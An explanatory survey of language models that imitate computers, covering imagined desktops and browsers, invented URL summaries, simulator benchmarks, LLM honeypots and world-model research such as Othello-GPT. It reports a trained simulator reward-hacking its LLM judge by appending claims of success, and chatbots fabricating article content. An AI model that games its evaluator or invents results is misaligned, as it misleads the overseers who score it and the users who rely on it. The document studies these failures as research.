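Anthropic released *Imagine with Claude* alongside its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 in autumn 2025, as a preview for some of its paying subscribers. It showed a desktop with icons and windows in the browser. Anthropic said it had no prewritten code or predetermined functions. Claude responded to each click by creating a window or changing part of an existing one, so it did not have to write a full page every time.

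In *AI desktop in Anthropic's browser*, Wintermeyer opened a terminal on this desktop and found that when he created or deleted imaginary files there, the change appeared in the file manager at the same time. Some of the content was real, because Claude searched the actual internet when he asked for a database of ten years of lottery numbers.

Wintermeyer also asked Claude to remove some yellow notes from the desktop. Claude's displayed reasoning shows that it had no information about what was on the screen, so it guessed what the notes might be called in the page's code and sent three commands to delete them. It worked that time, but the same request sometimes failed on a fresh desktop. The browser was storing the windows and notes, so this desktop, unlike Degrave's terminal, had a real record of its state, but Claude had no access to it.

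Each session could hold 100,000 tokens, and a user who reached that limit had to start again. The display showed 15,000 tokens in use after the notes were gone.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Web World Models*, use ordinary code to manage the machine state. When the user takes an action *a*, the code first computes the new state *p′* = f(*p*, *a*), where *p* is the part of the world that the code keeps. The model then samples the content *c*, the descriptions and dialogue, from a probability distribution π(*c* | *p′*). A character can't walk through a locked door, because the code decides whether the door opens before the model writes anything.

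The model has to return its content in a fixed format. In a game about exploring galaxies, for example, each planet must have an environment and a hazard. The format lets the code use the content but doesn't ensure that it's true. In a travel atlas of the real Earth, the model gave a point near Nairobi the theme "desert-bloom", which Feng and colleagues count as correct, although Nairobi is a fairly green city in the highlands.

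The game's galaxy has too many planets to store, so a model generates each one when a player arrives. A hash function turns the planet's coordinates into a number, called the seed, that is always the same for that place. The seed fixes the random choices the model makes as it writes, so the planet should look the same when the player comes back, even though nobody has saved it.

That works only while the model, the prompt and the settings stay the same, and many commercial services don't guarantee identical text even then. If a player destroys a city, it should still be in ruins when they return, so the code has to store that change because the coordinates can't supply it. The galaxy program saves the generated text in files under each seed, and it falls back on prewritten templates if the model is unavailable.

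In another of their programs, a sandbox game, the model generates a rule the first time two materials touch, such as life and fire producing ash. The program saves the rule and applies it from then on. Feng and colleagues support their approach with working demonstrations like these, but they don't measure how often the worlds become inconsistent.

*The Web of Babel* (2026) describes a browser that returns to the simpler idea of an address and a model. It is named after Jorge Luis Borges's story about a library of all possible books, almost all of them gibberish. Users connect the browser to a language model at their own expense and can visit any address, including the BBC's news site on 18 June 1815, the day of the Battle of Waterloo. The page's weather box shows heavy rain. Many histories mention the rain that soaked the battlefield, so the model could combine facts from them with the style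 of the BBC's pages.

Familiar addresses produce pages close to the real sites, while obscure ones produce stranger pages. The browser's imaginary Google returns results comparable to those of the real Google. Researchers now use imagined search results and websites like these to train other models.

Generating a page costs between 1 and 25 cents, depending on its size and the model. At that rate, generating a new page for each of a million views would cost between $10,000 and $250,000, which is a good reason to save pages and reuse them. The pages are also slow to appear, because modern web pages begin with a lot of styling code and scripts that the model has to write before any readable text.

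### When nobody asked for fiction

WebSim's users know that the page they asked for doesn't exist, but a chat model can also invent a page for someone who wants to read a real article. In *ChatGPT couldn't access the internet*, Willison (2023) found in March 2023 that many people were pasting web addresses into ChatGPT and believing the summaries it made up.

Willison tested this with four made-up addresses at the technology site Ars Technica. ChatGPT declined to summarize an article whose address claimed that Taylor Swift was secretly a panda, and another about her discovering a new breed of panda. It also declined one from March 2023 about Swift arguing for science education, because it took that month to be in the future. When Willison changed the year to 2021, ChatGPT summarized the article, and its summary included a tweet by Swift and a teachers' conference.

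The refusals were as misleading as the summary. Willison knew that ChatGPT had no web access, but after the first two refusals he briefly wondered whether OpenAI had added it, since a program that rejects false addresses seems to be checking them. ChatGPT was only estimating whether such an article was likely. GPT-4, which came out days later, also summarized the 2021 article, but described it as an opinion piece Swift had written for the site. If both models had read the page, they should have agreed on what it was.

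ChatGPT had less to work with when an address revealed little about the page. Willison pasted in a Google document's address, which was mostly random characters, and ChatGPT asked him for the text or a "publicly accessible link". The document was already open to anyone with the link, and no link would have helped. Microsoft's Bing chatbot handled the invented Swift article better because it could look up saved copies of pages in its search index. It found no copy of the article, reported that it was not available, and summarized other sources.

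Once ChatGPT could browse, it displayed a notice whenever it had opened a page. In August 2024, Willison added a note that his article no longer applied to ChatGPT, though other tools might still respond as if they had opened a URL when they hadn't. Assistants now usually pass a URL to a separate program. *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools* (2025) describes WebFetch, the tool Anthropic's coding assistant uses for this. It retrieves the page and returns an answer to a specific question about it, along with a few details of the request.

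The old behavior can return wherever that program is missing, for instance when a developer connects to a model directly without giving it any tools. Willison's check still works there. The user adds a few words to the address, confirms that no page exists at the new address, and asks for a summary again.

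## How faithful imagined computers are when measured

People noticed most of the errors described so far by chance, in single sessions. To measure how often an imagined computer is right, researchers record sessions on a real one. They give a model the start of a recorded session and the next command, have it predict the output, and compare the prediction with what the real machine printed.

### What counts as a right answer

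The strictest comparison accepts a prediction only if every character matches, so it rejects many good answers. For example, `ls -l` prints the time each file last changed, which a model cannot determine for a file that existed before the session. Scores based on textual similarity, like the one Ragsdale and Boppana used for their templates, give partial credit. But they barely fall when a single character is wrong, even if it is the one the user needed.

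AgentWorldBench, a test that *Qwen-AgentWorld* introduced in June 2026, divides output into three kinds of content and sets a different standard for each.

| Kind of content | What the prediction needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed by the commands and the session | An exact match | `cat` must print the text that is in the file |
| On the machine before the session | A plausible value in the right format | Any realistic version number for the compiler `gcc` |
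| Different on every run | The right format and range | A process number of 42731 when the real one was 18204 |

By these rules, Degrave's terminal could have a graphics processor or not, if nothing earlier had settled the question. Leaving files out of Neal's directory listing would count as an error, because he had created them.

To build the test, the researchers had five AI agents do tasks from nine existing benchmarks in real environments, including terminals, software projects, search engines, Android phones and web browsers. From these sessions they took 2,170 outputs for models to predict. In environments with a screen, the model reads and writes text descriptions of the screen.

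Another language model, GPT-5.2, compares each prediction with the real output and marks it from 1 to 5 on five criteria. Format covers structure, such as a correct shell prompt. Factuality covers file contents, search results and other stated facts. Consistency means agreement within the output and with earlier turns. Realism measures how typical the values and wording are of the real system, and quality measures whether the output is complete without padding. The final score is the average of the five marks, rescaled to 0 to 100. A score of 59 means an average mark a little above 3, not that 59% of the answers were right.

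The scores on this test are open to doubt because a language model assigns them. The researchers tried three models as judges. Gemini 3 Flash gave the highest scores and GPT-5.2 the lowest, but all three ranked the tested models in nearly the same order, so a model's rank is more informative than its score.

Judges that agree with each other can still share a weakness. When the researchers used a judge's scores to train their own model, it learned to add remarks such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" to its predicted output, which raised its scores without making the output more accurate. The researchers responded partly by basing a tenth of the reward on programs that check for correct answers, which such remarks don't affect.

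### Scores from 2024 to 2026

Wang, Todd and colleagues made an early measurement in *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (2024), using 31 small text games about science and common sense from the ByteSized32 collection. They gave GPT-4 the complete current state of a game and the player's action, usually with the rules, and asked for the next state.

When the state changed, GPT-4 predicted the new state correctly at most 59.9% of the time. Its accuracy reached 77.1% on the direct effects of an action, such as a tap being on after the player turns it on, but only 49.7% on changes that follow without further action, such as a cup filling under the tap. Computers also change without further action, for instance when a background program adds lines to a log. Many of GPT-4's errors involved arithmetic, common sense or scientific knowledge.

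GPT-4 was given the correct state every time, so its errors did not come from forgetting earlier events. A model that plays a terminal also has to work out the state itself. Wang and colleagues pointed out that a simulator with 59.9% accuracy per step would have about a 0.6% chance (0.599¹⁰) of completing ten steps without a mistake. That figure is too low for most terminal sessions, since many commands change nothing and a mistake about one file may never affect the others.

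On AgentWorldBench, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest on terminals in June 2026, at 59.18. The larger of two models the Qwen team trained for simulation came second with 57.73, and GPT-5.4 scored 53.69. No model scored above 37.82 on search, because search results depend on web pages that the session doesn't contain and that keep changing.

Factuality was the weakest of the five dimensions, while format and consistency were the strongest. Long and colleagues found the same pattern on terminals in October 2026, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 66.2 for format, 65.2 for consistency and 41.7 for factuality.

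Newer models have improved little on this test. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.76 overall on terminals, below Claude Opus 4.8. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 60.65. The test has only 354 terminal predictions, so a gap of a point or two may be due to chance. Stronger models have come out since.

Training helps more. In one experiment, the Qwen team took a model with no special training in simulation and trained it on terminal sessions alone, using the judge's marks as the main reward. Its terminal score rose from 32.8 to 47.0. Its scores also rose in three areas the training did not cover, from 52.0 to 63.5 on software projects, from 20.2 to 32.0 on search and from 53.5 to 58.5 on calls to other software tools.

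*Qwen-AgentWorld* attributes these gains to general knowledge of how environments respond to actions, such as how errors spread from one step to the next. That may be partly right, but the same five criteria apply in every domain, so the model could also have learned what the judge rewards. The gains in the other domains appeared within the first ten training steps, which seems early for a model to have learned much about how computers work.

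### The replay test

All these scores come from single steps. Before each prediction, the model reads a history that a real environment produced, so its own earlier mistakes can't mislead it. When someone uses an imagined computer, the history includes the model's own replies, so a mistake in one reply can lead to mistakes in later ones.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, devised a test that takes this into account. An AI agent attempts a set of tasks in a real environment and again in a simulation of it. The researchers then replay the actions it chose in the simulation, in the same order, in the real environment. If the simulation was faithful, they should work there too. The researchers divide the success rate of the replayed actions by the agent's ordinary success rate in the real environment. They call the result the consistency ratio, but it measures faithfulness,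 because it compares the simulation with the real environment.

One test environment was ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. On single predictions, the best prompted model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which exactly matched the game's response 77% of the time after seeing three examples. A model with only 7 billion parameters matched it 99.87% of the time after training on 40,000 recorded games. The simulation also started with a full description of the house, so the model didn't have to invent what was in a closed drawer, whereas an imagined terminal has to invent the contents of an unopened file.

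In the replay test, this trained model averaged a ratio of 0.96 across seven agents. The same kind of model averaged only 0.67 in WebShop, an online shop used for testing agents. It could not predict which products a search would bring up. When Li and colleagues started the simulation with real search results, the ratio for one agent, GPT-4o, rose from 0.56 to nearly 1.

The ratio also depended on which agent was using the simulator. The training sessions came from GPT-4o, and weaker agents often took actions that those sessions didn't cover. In SciWorld, a game about science experiments, the researchers trained one simulator on GPT-4o's sessions and another on the same number of sessions from four different agents. The ratio for the weaker GPT-4o-mini was 0.49 with the first simulator and 0.81 with the second, although neither training set included its own sessions. A person who types unusual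 commands into an imagined terminal can probably expect more errors than someone following a tutorial.

### The "put" command that did nothing

Long and colleagues ran the replay test on a prompt-only simulation and on their own system, Trace2Env, which records the state separately. The table's middle columns show how many tasks the agent completed in each simulation and how many of the action sequences that completed them also succeeded in the real game.

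| Game | Simulation | Real game | Inside simulation | Replayed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Prompt only | 93% | 97% | 3% | 0.032 |
| ALFWorld | Trace2Env | 93% | 88% | 85% | 0.914 |
| SciWorld | Prompt only | 85% | 92.5% | 45% | 0.529 |
| SciWorld | Trace2Env | 85% | 87.5% | 60% | 0.706 |

One ALFWorld task shows how 97% could turn into 3%. The agent had to find two tissue boxes and place them on a coffee table. It picked up one and typed `put tissuebox 2 on coffeetable 1`. The real game doesn't accept this command and prints "Nothing happens." The prompted model instead generated a message that the box was now on the table.

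Every later response was consistent with that reply. The agent went to another box, and the model let it pick that box up because its hands were supposedly empty. It then "put" the box on the table, and the simulation reported success. In the replay, the first `put` did nothing, so the agent was still holding the first box and could not pick up the second. The last `put` failed as well, and the agent ended the real game with a box in its hands and nothing on the table.

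LangChain's terminal made the same kind of mistake when it printed the Docker greeting despite a missing quotation mark. In both cases the model produced the result the user wanted when the real system would not have. Such a mistake can be harder to notice in a consistent simulation, because no later output contradicts it.

The prompted model could have got most of its responses right and still ended up at 3%. Most ALFWorld tasks end with placing an object somewhere, so a mistake about the command for placing objects could ruin nearly all of them. An imagined terminal that handled everything correctly except saving files would do just as badly on tasks that end with a saved file.

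The prompted simulation also made the tasks easier, so the agent succeeded more often in it than in the real game. In the Trace2Env simulation, the agent succeeded slightly less often than in the real game. Choosing the simulation with the higher success rate would therefore have meant choosing the less faithful one.

### What a separate record adds

Trace2Env is for systems that researchers can no longer run but still have logs from. A language model first turns the logs into what Long and colleagues call a worldbook. It lists the possible actions, the kinds of fact worth recording, and rules inferred from the logs, with logged examples that support them. For ALFWorld, the worldbook came from 40 successful games.

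When a user enters a command, the model can look things up in the worldbook before it answers. It then proposes an output õ together with a list of changes to the state, Δ:

(Δ, õ) ~ P(Δ, o | d, a, K, ŝ, M)

Here *d* is the description of the environment and *a* is the command, as in the formula for a prompted model. *K* is the worldbook, which stays the same across sessions. The recorded state ŝ contains what is currently true, and *M* contains the earlier commands and outputs. An ordinary program tries the proposed changes on a copy of the state and checks them against the worldbook before saving them. The system treats any fact missing from ŝ as unknown, so a file may exist even if nobody has mentioned it.

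This handles silent changes directly. When a user deletes a file, the model can record the deletion at once instead of having to find the command later in a long transcript.

In the tissue-box task, the agent made the same mistake with `put`, and Trace2Env correctly replied that nothing happened. The state still had the agent holding the box, so the box appeared when the agent checked its inventory. The agent then typed `help`, saw `move` in the list of commands, and used it to put both boxes on the table. The same actions worked in the real game.

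The separate record was only part of what raised the replay rate from 3% to 85%. The worldbook supplied the rule that an invalid command does nothing, and the record preserved the result. Without that rule, the record could have stored the false placement. Long and colleagues didn't run ALFWorld with either part alone, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

The system's parts were tested separately on AgentWorldBench's terminal sessions. The full system scored 64.89, and removing the state record lowered the score by only about one point, which could be chance. This is a poor test of the state record, though, because the model gets the true history before every prediction. Adding logged examples to a worldbook that already had rules raised the score by about four points.

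In another terminal example, Trace2Env used both its state record and its logs. The user ran `pip install pandas`, which installs a Python library along with any other packages it needs. The real command installed pandas and two other packages. It didn't install numpy, which pandas also needs, because an earlier command had already done so. A prompted model predicted that only pandas would be installed. Trace2Env had numpy in its state record and a log of a similar installation that included the other two packages, and it predicted all three installed packages with the right version numbers.

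On terminals, Trace2Env made an average of five model calls per output, costing about 19 cents in total, compared with one call and about 4 cents for the prompt alone. Each output took 38 seconds instead of 26, which is much too slow for anyone who wants to use it like a real terminal.

### Errors that change what the user does

A predicted page can be almost entirely right and still omit what an agent needs for its next action. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Beyond State Consistency* with pages from WebShop. On some pages they removed the product an agent was about to choose, and on others they removed several products it didn't need. A useful score should penalize the first change more, since it makes the agent's next action impossible.

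| Score for the altered page | Needed product missing | Irrelevant products missing |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 0.961 | 0.803 |
| BERTScore, a measure of similar meaning | 0.974 | 0.859 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.824 | 0.466 |
| Effect on the agent's next action | 0.100 | 0.763 |

The first three scores favored the page without the needed product, because it had lost less text. Exact matching gave both pages zero. The same thing could happen with a directory listing that leaves out only the file the user is looking for.

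The last row is the researchers' own measure. They take the action that an agent chose after seeing the real page and ask a fixed language model how likely that action is, first after the real page and then after the predicted one. If ℓ stands for the average log probability per token of the action, the score is

R = −|ℓ(predicted page) − ℓ(real page)|

R is zero when the two pages make the action equally likely, and it falls further below zero the more those probabilities differ. A predicted page also scores lower if it makes the action too likely, for instance by leaving out a price limit that should have made the agent less likely to take it. The table shows R converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

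Huang and colleagues used R to further train the WebShop simulator from *From Word to World*. They also changed the replay test to count how many of the tasks the agent completed in the real shop also succeeded in the replay. The original ratio compares only totals, so it would be 1 if an agent completed tasks A and B in the real shop and its replayed actions completed C and D, even though no task succeeded in both.

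Before the extra training, the simulator matched the real page exactly 79.05% of the time. But only 34.5% of the tasks that one agent, Qwen3-8B, could complete in the real shop succeeded in the replay. Training with R raised that success rate to 48.3%, while exact matches barely changed, at 79.19%. The rate for GPT-4o rose less, from 76% to 84%, and the rate for GPT-5 rose by only one point. R is based only on the next action, so it can miss an error whose effects appear much later, such as a wrong setting in a file that the user won't open until the end.

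### Decoy servers

Security researchers can use an imagined computer as a honeypot, which has to keep intruders busy and reveal what they do. A language model can offer intruders a shell without giving them a real machine to damage. Its output has to be believable but not necessarily faithful, because an intruder can't see what a real server would have printed.

In an early test, *LLM in the Shell* (2023), people judged 90% of a model's answers to be consistent with a Linux shell. At that rate, if errors were independent, only about 35% of ten-command sessions would have no answers that looked wrong.

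Sladić, Valeros and colleagues (*VelLMes*, 2025) tested whole sessions. They randomly gave each of 89 people either a real shell or an imitation and asked which it was. About 30% of those given the imitation believed it was real. The imitation might fool more people in practice, because the participants knew they might be dealing with a decoy, which most intruders don't know for certain.

The researchers also put some of their decoys on the open internet, where the decoys responded correctly to most of the commands they received. This is consistent with the first result, because many attacks on such servers come from scripts that send a fixed list of common commands, while a suspicious person can choose commands to expose the decoy.

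Most other tests have used simpler conditions. Pranjay Malhotra compared models' answers with real output for 138 commands, mostly one at a time, and acknowledged that this could not capture what happens when one command depends on another. *HydraPoT* (2026) uses 2,179 commands from 109 recorded attacks and runs the same sequences on a real Ubuntu machine. It measures the decoy's faithfulness by how similar its output is to the real output. It also uses a language model to score the decoy, giving it the command and a description of the machine but not the real output. An intruder would have much the same information, so this second score measures how believable the decoy is.

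An intruder may also need accurate details to plan the next step, so *ReconPotBench* (2026) compares a decoy's answers with those of a real host and checks whether the accumulated output would help an attacker continue exploring. *Honeyval* (2026) tested imitation web services on AI agents acting as attackers. Decoys that used language models kept the agents engaged for significantly longer than decoys with fixed rules.

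Some checks don't depend on the text. *SoK* lists several things that a language model can't imitate by writing, including the exact timing of responses, real network traffic and the creation of real files. An intruder can tell a decoy server to contact a machine the intruder controls. The decoy may print a perfect record of a successful connection, but nothing will reach that machine. Some botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, already test whether new machines can launch further attacks.

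### Agents trained in a fictional web

Researchers can also measure a simulation by what an agent learns in it. The Qwen team created 1,000 fictional worlds, each with a database of 300 to 500 rows of invented facts, such as a ranking of made-up smartphones from 2029. An agent had to answer questions about such a world by searching its web, and *Qwen-AgentWorld*'s larger simulator wrote the search results and pages. The researchers knew the right answers because they had taken them from the databases.

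They then tested the agents on WideSearch, a set of 200 tasks that require collecting facts from the real web into a table. Item F1 scores the table's cells by combining the share of the agent's entries that are correct with the share of the correct entries that it found. Training in the fictional worlds raised this score from 34.0 to 50.3 for a 35-billion-parameter agent and from 70.1 to 74.0 for a much larger one.

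The agents could learn how to search, for example when to reword a query and when to open a page. They can't have learned facts about the real world, because the pages were entirely made up. To teach searching, the simulation had to be consistent and its search engine had to work broadly like a real one, but its facts didn't have to be true. Invented facts even helped, because the agent couldn't answer from memory and had to use the search engine.

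The researchers also trained the smaller agent with a live search engine, and it reached 45.6. This doesn't mean that an imagined web is generally better for training than a real one, because the simulator had instructions to leave the full answer out of the short summaries on its results page. The agent had to open pages to find it. During training, the agent in the fictional web went from opening about 2.5 pages per task to about 4. With the live engine, whose summaries often contained enough to answer the question, this fell to about 1.5. At least some of the difference probably comes from the withheld answers, which made the simulation less like an ordinary search engine. A live engine with shortened summaries might have taught the same habit, but the researchers didn't try one.

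Faithfulness mattered more when the researchers trained agents to use other software tools. When the simulator lacked detailed instructions about each service's hidden state and how it should respond, the agent's score on Tool Decathlon, a test with 32 real applications, fell slightly from 32.4 to 31.5. With those instructions, which also introduced deliberate faults such as failed requests, the score rose to 36.1. The researchers attribute the first result to responses that were not faithful enough, because the simulator had too little information about the services it was imitating.

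## What the imagined computer shows about what a model represents

Tests of faithfulness measure how often an imagined computer is right, but they don't show whether the model represents a computer or only the text that computers produce. Karan Malhotra took the more ambitious view when he demonstrated WorldSim in a talk that Latent Space recorded. He argued that large language models have very good models of the world. They can predict that a bouncy ball will bounce, for example, and he thought their consistency across many such facts turned prediction into simulation.

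### The argument from coherence

Applied to a terminal, the argument runs as follows.

1. The output depends on earlier commands in the way a real machine's output would.
2. The combinations of commands are too new for the model to have memorized the answers.
3. So the model carries something that does the work of machine state.

The sessions support only a weaker version of the claim about earlier commands, that the output often, but not always, depends on them in the right way. ChatGPT ran Neal's program from the directory he had moved it to, but it also left his files out of a listing. In the simulated ALFWorld, a single mistake about one command ruined nearly every task.

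Even the weaker premise needs support from sessions that nobody has selected. Malhotra's interface let him go back a step when Claude refused a request. He also excused errors. When he told WorldSim to create Twitter, it created the site at the same time as the universe, so Twitter existed for 4.5 billion years before anyone posted a tweet. Malhotra blamed his own instruction. When he looked up a simulated user, he told his audience not to expect the numbers to be right. Few errors can count against a simulation when the user is this forgiving. But selection and forgiveness can't explain everything, because benchmarks such as AgentWorldBench fix the commands in advance and score every answer.

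The premise about novelty is easier to defend. Someone who chooses among 20 commands at each of ten steps can produce about ten trillion different sessions, even without counting file names, and no model can have memorized more than a tiny fraction of them. But a new session can consist entirely of familiar steps. For example, a model can copy the text beside a file's name without anything like a file system, even if that name did not appear in its training data.

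A model that knows output formats can also appear to know the state of the machine. Long and colleagues had to separate the two kinds of knowledge when they built Trace2Env. An old log may show how `cat` displays a file without showing that the file exists in the current session, so their system marks some logged examples as reliable for format only. A model can likewise write a correctly formatted "No such file or directory" message about a file that should be there.

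Many outputs hardly depend on the state. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a simplified version of the game Connect 4. Two players drop discs into seven columns until all are full, and the only illegal move is to choose a full column. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, without looking at the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Similarly, in a terminal session, printing nothing after `mkdir` or `cp` is usually right whatever is on the disk.

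None of these explanations accounts well for Neal's moved program, because ChatGPT could not simply copy the output from beside the program's new name. The argument therefore establishes that, at least sometimes, the model works out a fact about the state that no line of the transcript gives directly. But the model could work out that one fact when the user asks for it, using the transcript as its storage, so "something that does the work of machine state" suggests a fuller record than the evidence requires.

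### Four accounts of the model

In 2022, before ChatGPT, some people who had spent a long time generating text with GPT-3 described the model as a simulator. They argued that training on prediction gives it something like laws of physics for text, a fixed rule for continuing any starting text. The process it simulates can be a person, a terminal or the weather. Two students obey the same laws of physics, yet one may fail an exam that the other passes, so the failure isn't evidence of a limit in those laws. By the same reasoning, a wrong answer from one imagined terminal doesn't show what the model could do with a different prompt.

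If this is right, many errors should come from text that doesn't specify which process to simulate. WorldSim's `world_sim.exe` fits this explanation well, and so do files whose contents the model generates only when a user opens them.

The simulator account can be hard to disprove, however, because any wrong output can count as a correct simulation of some other computer, such as one that miscounts. One could test the account by specifying the machine more and more exactly and repeating the same commands. Errors that come from simulating the wrong process should then become rarer, while errors in long calculations should remain.

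Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds describe a chatbot as playing a role. They also use the language of simulators, so the two accounts overlap, but theirs emphasizes the difference between a performer and a part. On this account, we would expect the chatbot to slip out of its part at times and to improvise where it has no script. First-person refusals and leaked remarks about what the user wants are slips of this kind, and ChatGPT's invented count of the names in `/bin` looks like improvisation. But the account doesn't predict which calculations will fail, since a performer who knew Unix perfectly could play a computer without mistakes.

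Sceptics doubt that a language model imitating a computer has any internal model of one. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) answer an argument by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. As they report it, Bender and Koller treat the fact that language models learn from text, without any explicit representation of the world outside it, as evidence that they can't represent meaning at all. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) describe a related suspicion, that models succeed by memorizing "surface statistics", a long list of correlations in the text, without any model of the process that produced the text.

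The sceptical account predicts that an imagined terminal will produce familiar text even when a real machine would do something else. Neal's unbroken countdowns fit this prediction, as do ChatGPT's sorting of letters that were all on one line and the benchmark results, where models score much better on format than on facts. The program Neal moved is harder for the sceptic to explain, unless the list of correlations includes rules general enough to track a file from one directory to another, and such a list begins to resemble a model of a file system.

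A middle position is that the language model has many partial models that each work in a limited range of situations. Its success should then depend on how the user asks. For example, ChatGPT could display Neal's file `x` by name but left it out of a listing, although both answers depend on the same fact. This account covers more of the known errors than the others, partly because it is vague about what the partial models are. It is stronger when someone identifies a partial model and predicts its failures, as Tang and colleagues did with CodeLlama's marks for removed objects.

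### When the simulated thing is a machine

Errors are easier to measure in a simulated computer than in a simulated person, because a command on a real computer usually has one right output. A person could usually answer a question in several ways. If Lisa, the invented visitor to the chatroom, says that she grew up in Ohio, a real Lisa might have said something else the next day. Even a poor simulation of her is therefore hard to prove wrong, since its errors can pass as personality.

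Part of the sceptical argument is also weaker for a computer terminal than for a physical object. The word "apple" refers to a fruit, which no text contains, so a model might use the word well and still lack something. But a terminal's output is itself text, so a model that predicted the right output after every possible sequence of commands would leave out nothing that a user could discover by typing. The sceptic can still object that no actual model does this, but that is a dispute about errors, which researchers can count.

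One can also prove that two different histories leave a machine in the same state. There is no clear equivalent for people, since someone who hears a secret and promises to forget it is not in the same state as someone who never heard it. Vafa and colleagues based their test on this property of machines. Earlier researchers had looked for the state directly in a model's internal activity.

### Beakers and chests

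Li, Nye and Andreas studied BART and T5, two language models from before ChatGPT. They trained the models further on instructions for pouring coloured liquids between beakers and on a text adventure with rooms, chests and keys. They then trained a probe to read facts about the current situation from the models' internal activity. One such fact is that a chest is empty after a player takes the only key out of it, which the text may not mention.

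For T5, the probe got every fact about a beaker right 75.5% of the time, compared with 62.7% for assuming that nothing had changed. The probe recovered the complete state of all the beakers in only 14.3% of cases, and the complete state of the adventure in 53.8%. Kim and Schuster later found a flaw in the beaker experiment.

A probe can find information that the model never uses, so the researchers also changed the model's activity. They wrote two texts that began with the same beakers, but the first beaker was emptied in one text and the second beaker in the other. They then copied the activity that represented the second beaker from the second text into the first text. Neither text described both beakers as empty, but after the change T5 produced instructions that made sense with both empty 75.4% of the time, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two original texts.

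This is better evidence than the probe alone, because the borrowed activity changed what the model wrote. But the experiment used only emptied beakers, which Kim and Schuster had identified as an easy case. Li, Nye and Andreas also say they didn't test whether errors in the internal state caused the models' mistakes.

The result doesn't transfer directly to ChatGPT either. BART and T5 read all of their input before they write anything, so their activity at the first mention of a beaker can reflect what happens to it later. Models like ChatGPT process text from left to right, so their activity at the line where a user creates a file can't reflect a later deletion. They have to represent the deletion somewhere else.

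*Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) added descriptions of the beakers' true state to the training text. The model then predicted both the state and the next instruction better. Evidently, it could keep a better record of the state than it had learned to keep from the instructions alone.

### Othello-GPT

Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small GPT model on the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, and a move flips any of the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. The training text contained only the names of the squares where players had moved. It never mentioned a board or recorded the flips, just as a terminal prints nothing when a file is deleted.

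After the model was trained on 20 million random games, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. To rule out memorization, the researchers trained another model without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. When tested on games with all four openings, the new model's top prediction was illegal only 0.02% of the time. Its training data could have included some of the same board positions, reached through other openings, but it can't have memorized the sequences of moves in the games that were removed.

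The researchers then trained probes to read the board from the model's activity. The best probe was wrong about 1.7% of the squares, compared with about 26% for probes trained on an untrained network. They then used the probe to change the model's activity until the probe's output showed a board with one disc altered. If the model used this representation, it should now predict moves that are legal on the altered board.

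The predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. On average, the list contained 0.12 errors, counting both illegal moves it included and legal moves it missed. The original predictions had contained 2.68 errors when compared with the altered board. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game could produce, with 0.06 errors instead of 2.59. Copying can't explain this, because no text could have contained the answer for those boards.

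A simple probe, which only computes a weighted sum of the model's activity, had failed to find the board. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the model represented discs as belonging to the current player or the opponent, whereas the earlier probes had looked for black and white discs. Changing the labels to match raised a simple probe's accuracy from about 75% to more than 99%. The researchers could also flip a disc in the model's representation by adding a single pattern of activity at each layer. A probe may therefore fail only because the researcher looked for the wrong description of the state. A search for files inside a language model could fail in the same way if the model represented, for example, changes since the last directory listing.

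Nanda and colleagues also found that the model had another way to find legal moves besides using its internal board. In the second half of a game, it often computed the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where it completed the board. With most squares full, it may be able to find the legal moves from simpler clues. Changing the internal board still changed the model's moves, so it seems to have used both methods.

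The result holds for more than one network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They found that all seven learned the layout of the board, with up to 99% accuracy, and that their internal features were similar.

Later researchers analyzed parts of the original Othello-GPT and found many small rules where they had hoped for one compact procedure. One rule applies when a player moves at A4 and the next two squares in the row are occupied. It makes the model more likely to treat the three squares beside A4 as the opponent's, even in some positions where they aren't. Later layers usually correct the mistake. Other parts of the network respond mainly to the number of moves played, which helps because corner squares can't be legal moves at the start.

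This seems to support the idea of many partial models, but small rules can also add up to a proper record of the board, as long as they cover every case. The network has only eight layers, so it can't work through as many as 60 moves one after another and may have to make many local checks in parallel. A compiled program for finding legal moves also performs a long series of local checks, and someone who saw only those checks might not recognize the program.

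Othello-GPT shows that a network can learn from text alone to represent a hidden state and use it to choose its output, which contradicts the claim that prediction could never produce such a representation. It is much weaker evidence about ChatGPT's imagined terminal, because Othello-GPT was trained on 20 million games with one small board and one set of rules, whereas Linux sessions were a tiny part of ChatGPT's training data.

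### Same state, same predictions

Vafa and colleagues wanted a test that would work without looking inside the model. They started from the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result from the 1950s about simple machines. Suppose *h*₁ and *h*₂ are two histories, and out(*h*, *x*) is everything the machine prints if the user continues history *h* with the commands *x*. For a terminal, the idea is that the two histories lead to the same state exactly when

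out(*h*₁, *x*) = out(*h*₂, *x*) for every sequence of commands *x*

Suppose one user types `touch a`, which creates an empty file, and then `rm a`, which deletes it. Another user does nothing. The two machines should now give the same responses to `ls`, `cat a` and any later command, so a model that has learned how files work should make the same predictions for both. Vafa and colleagues call this compression. The model fails if it still lists `a` for the first user.

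A model could pass that test by ignoring the history, so a second requirement, called distinction, is needed. If the first user creates `a` and leaves it there, the model should predict different output from `ls` for the two users and the same output from `pwd`. Sometimes the difference shows only after several commands. In the Connect 4 example, two boards may allow the same moves for hundreds of turns before a column fills up on one of them.

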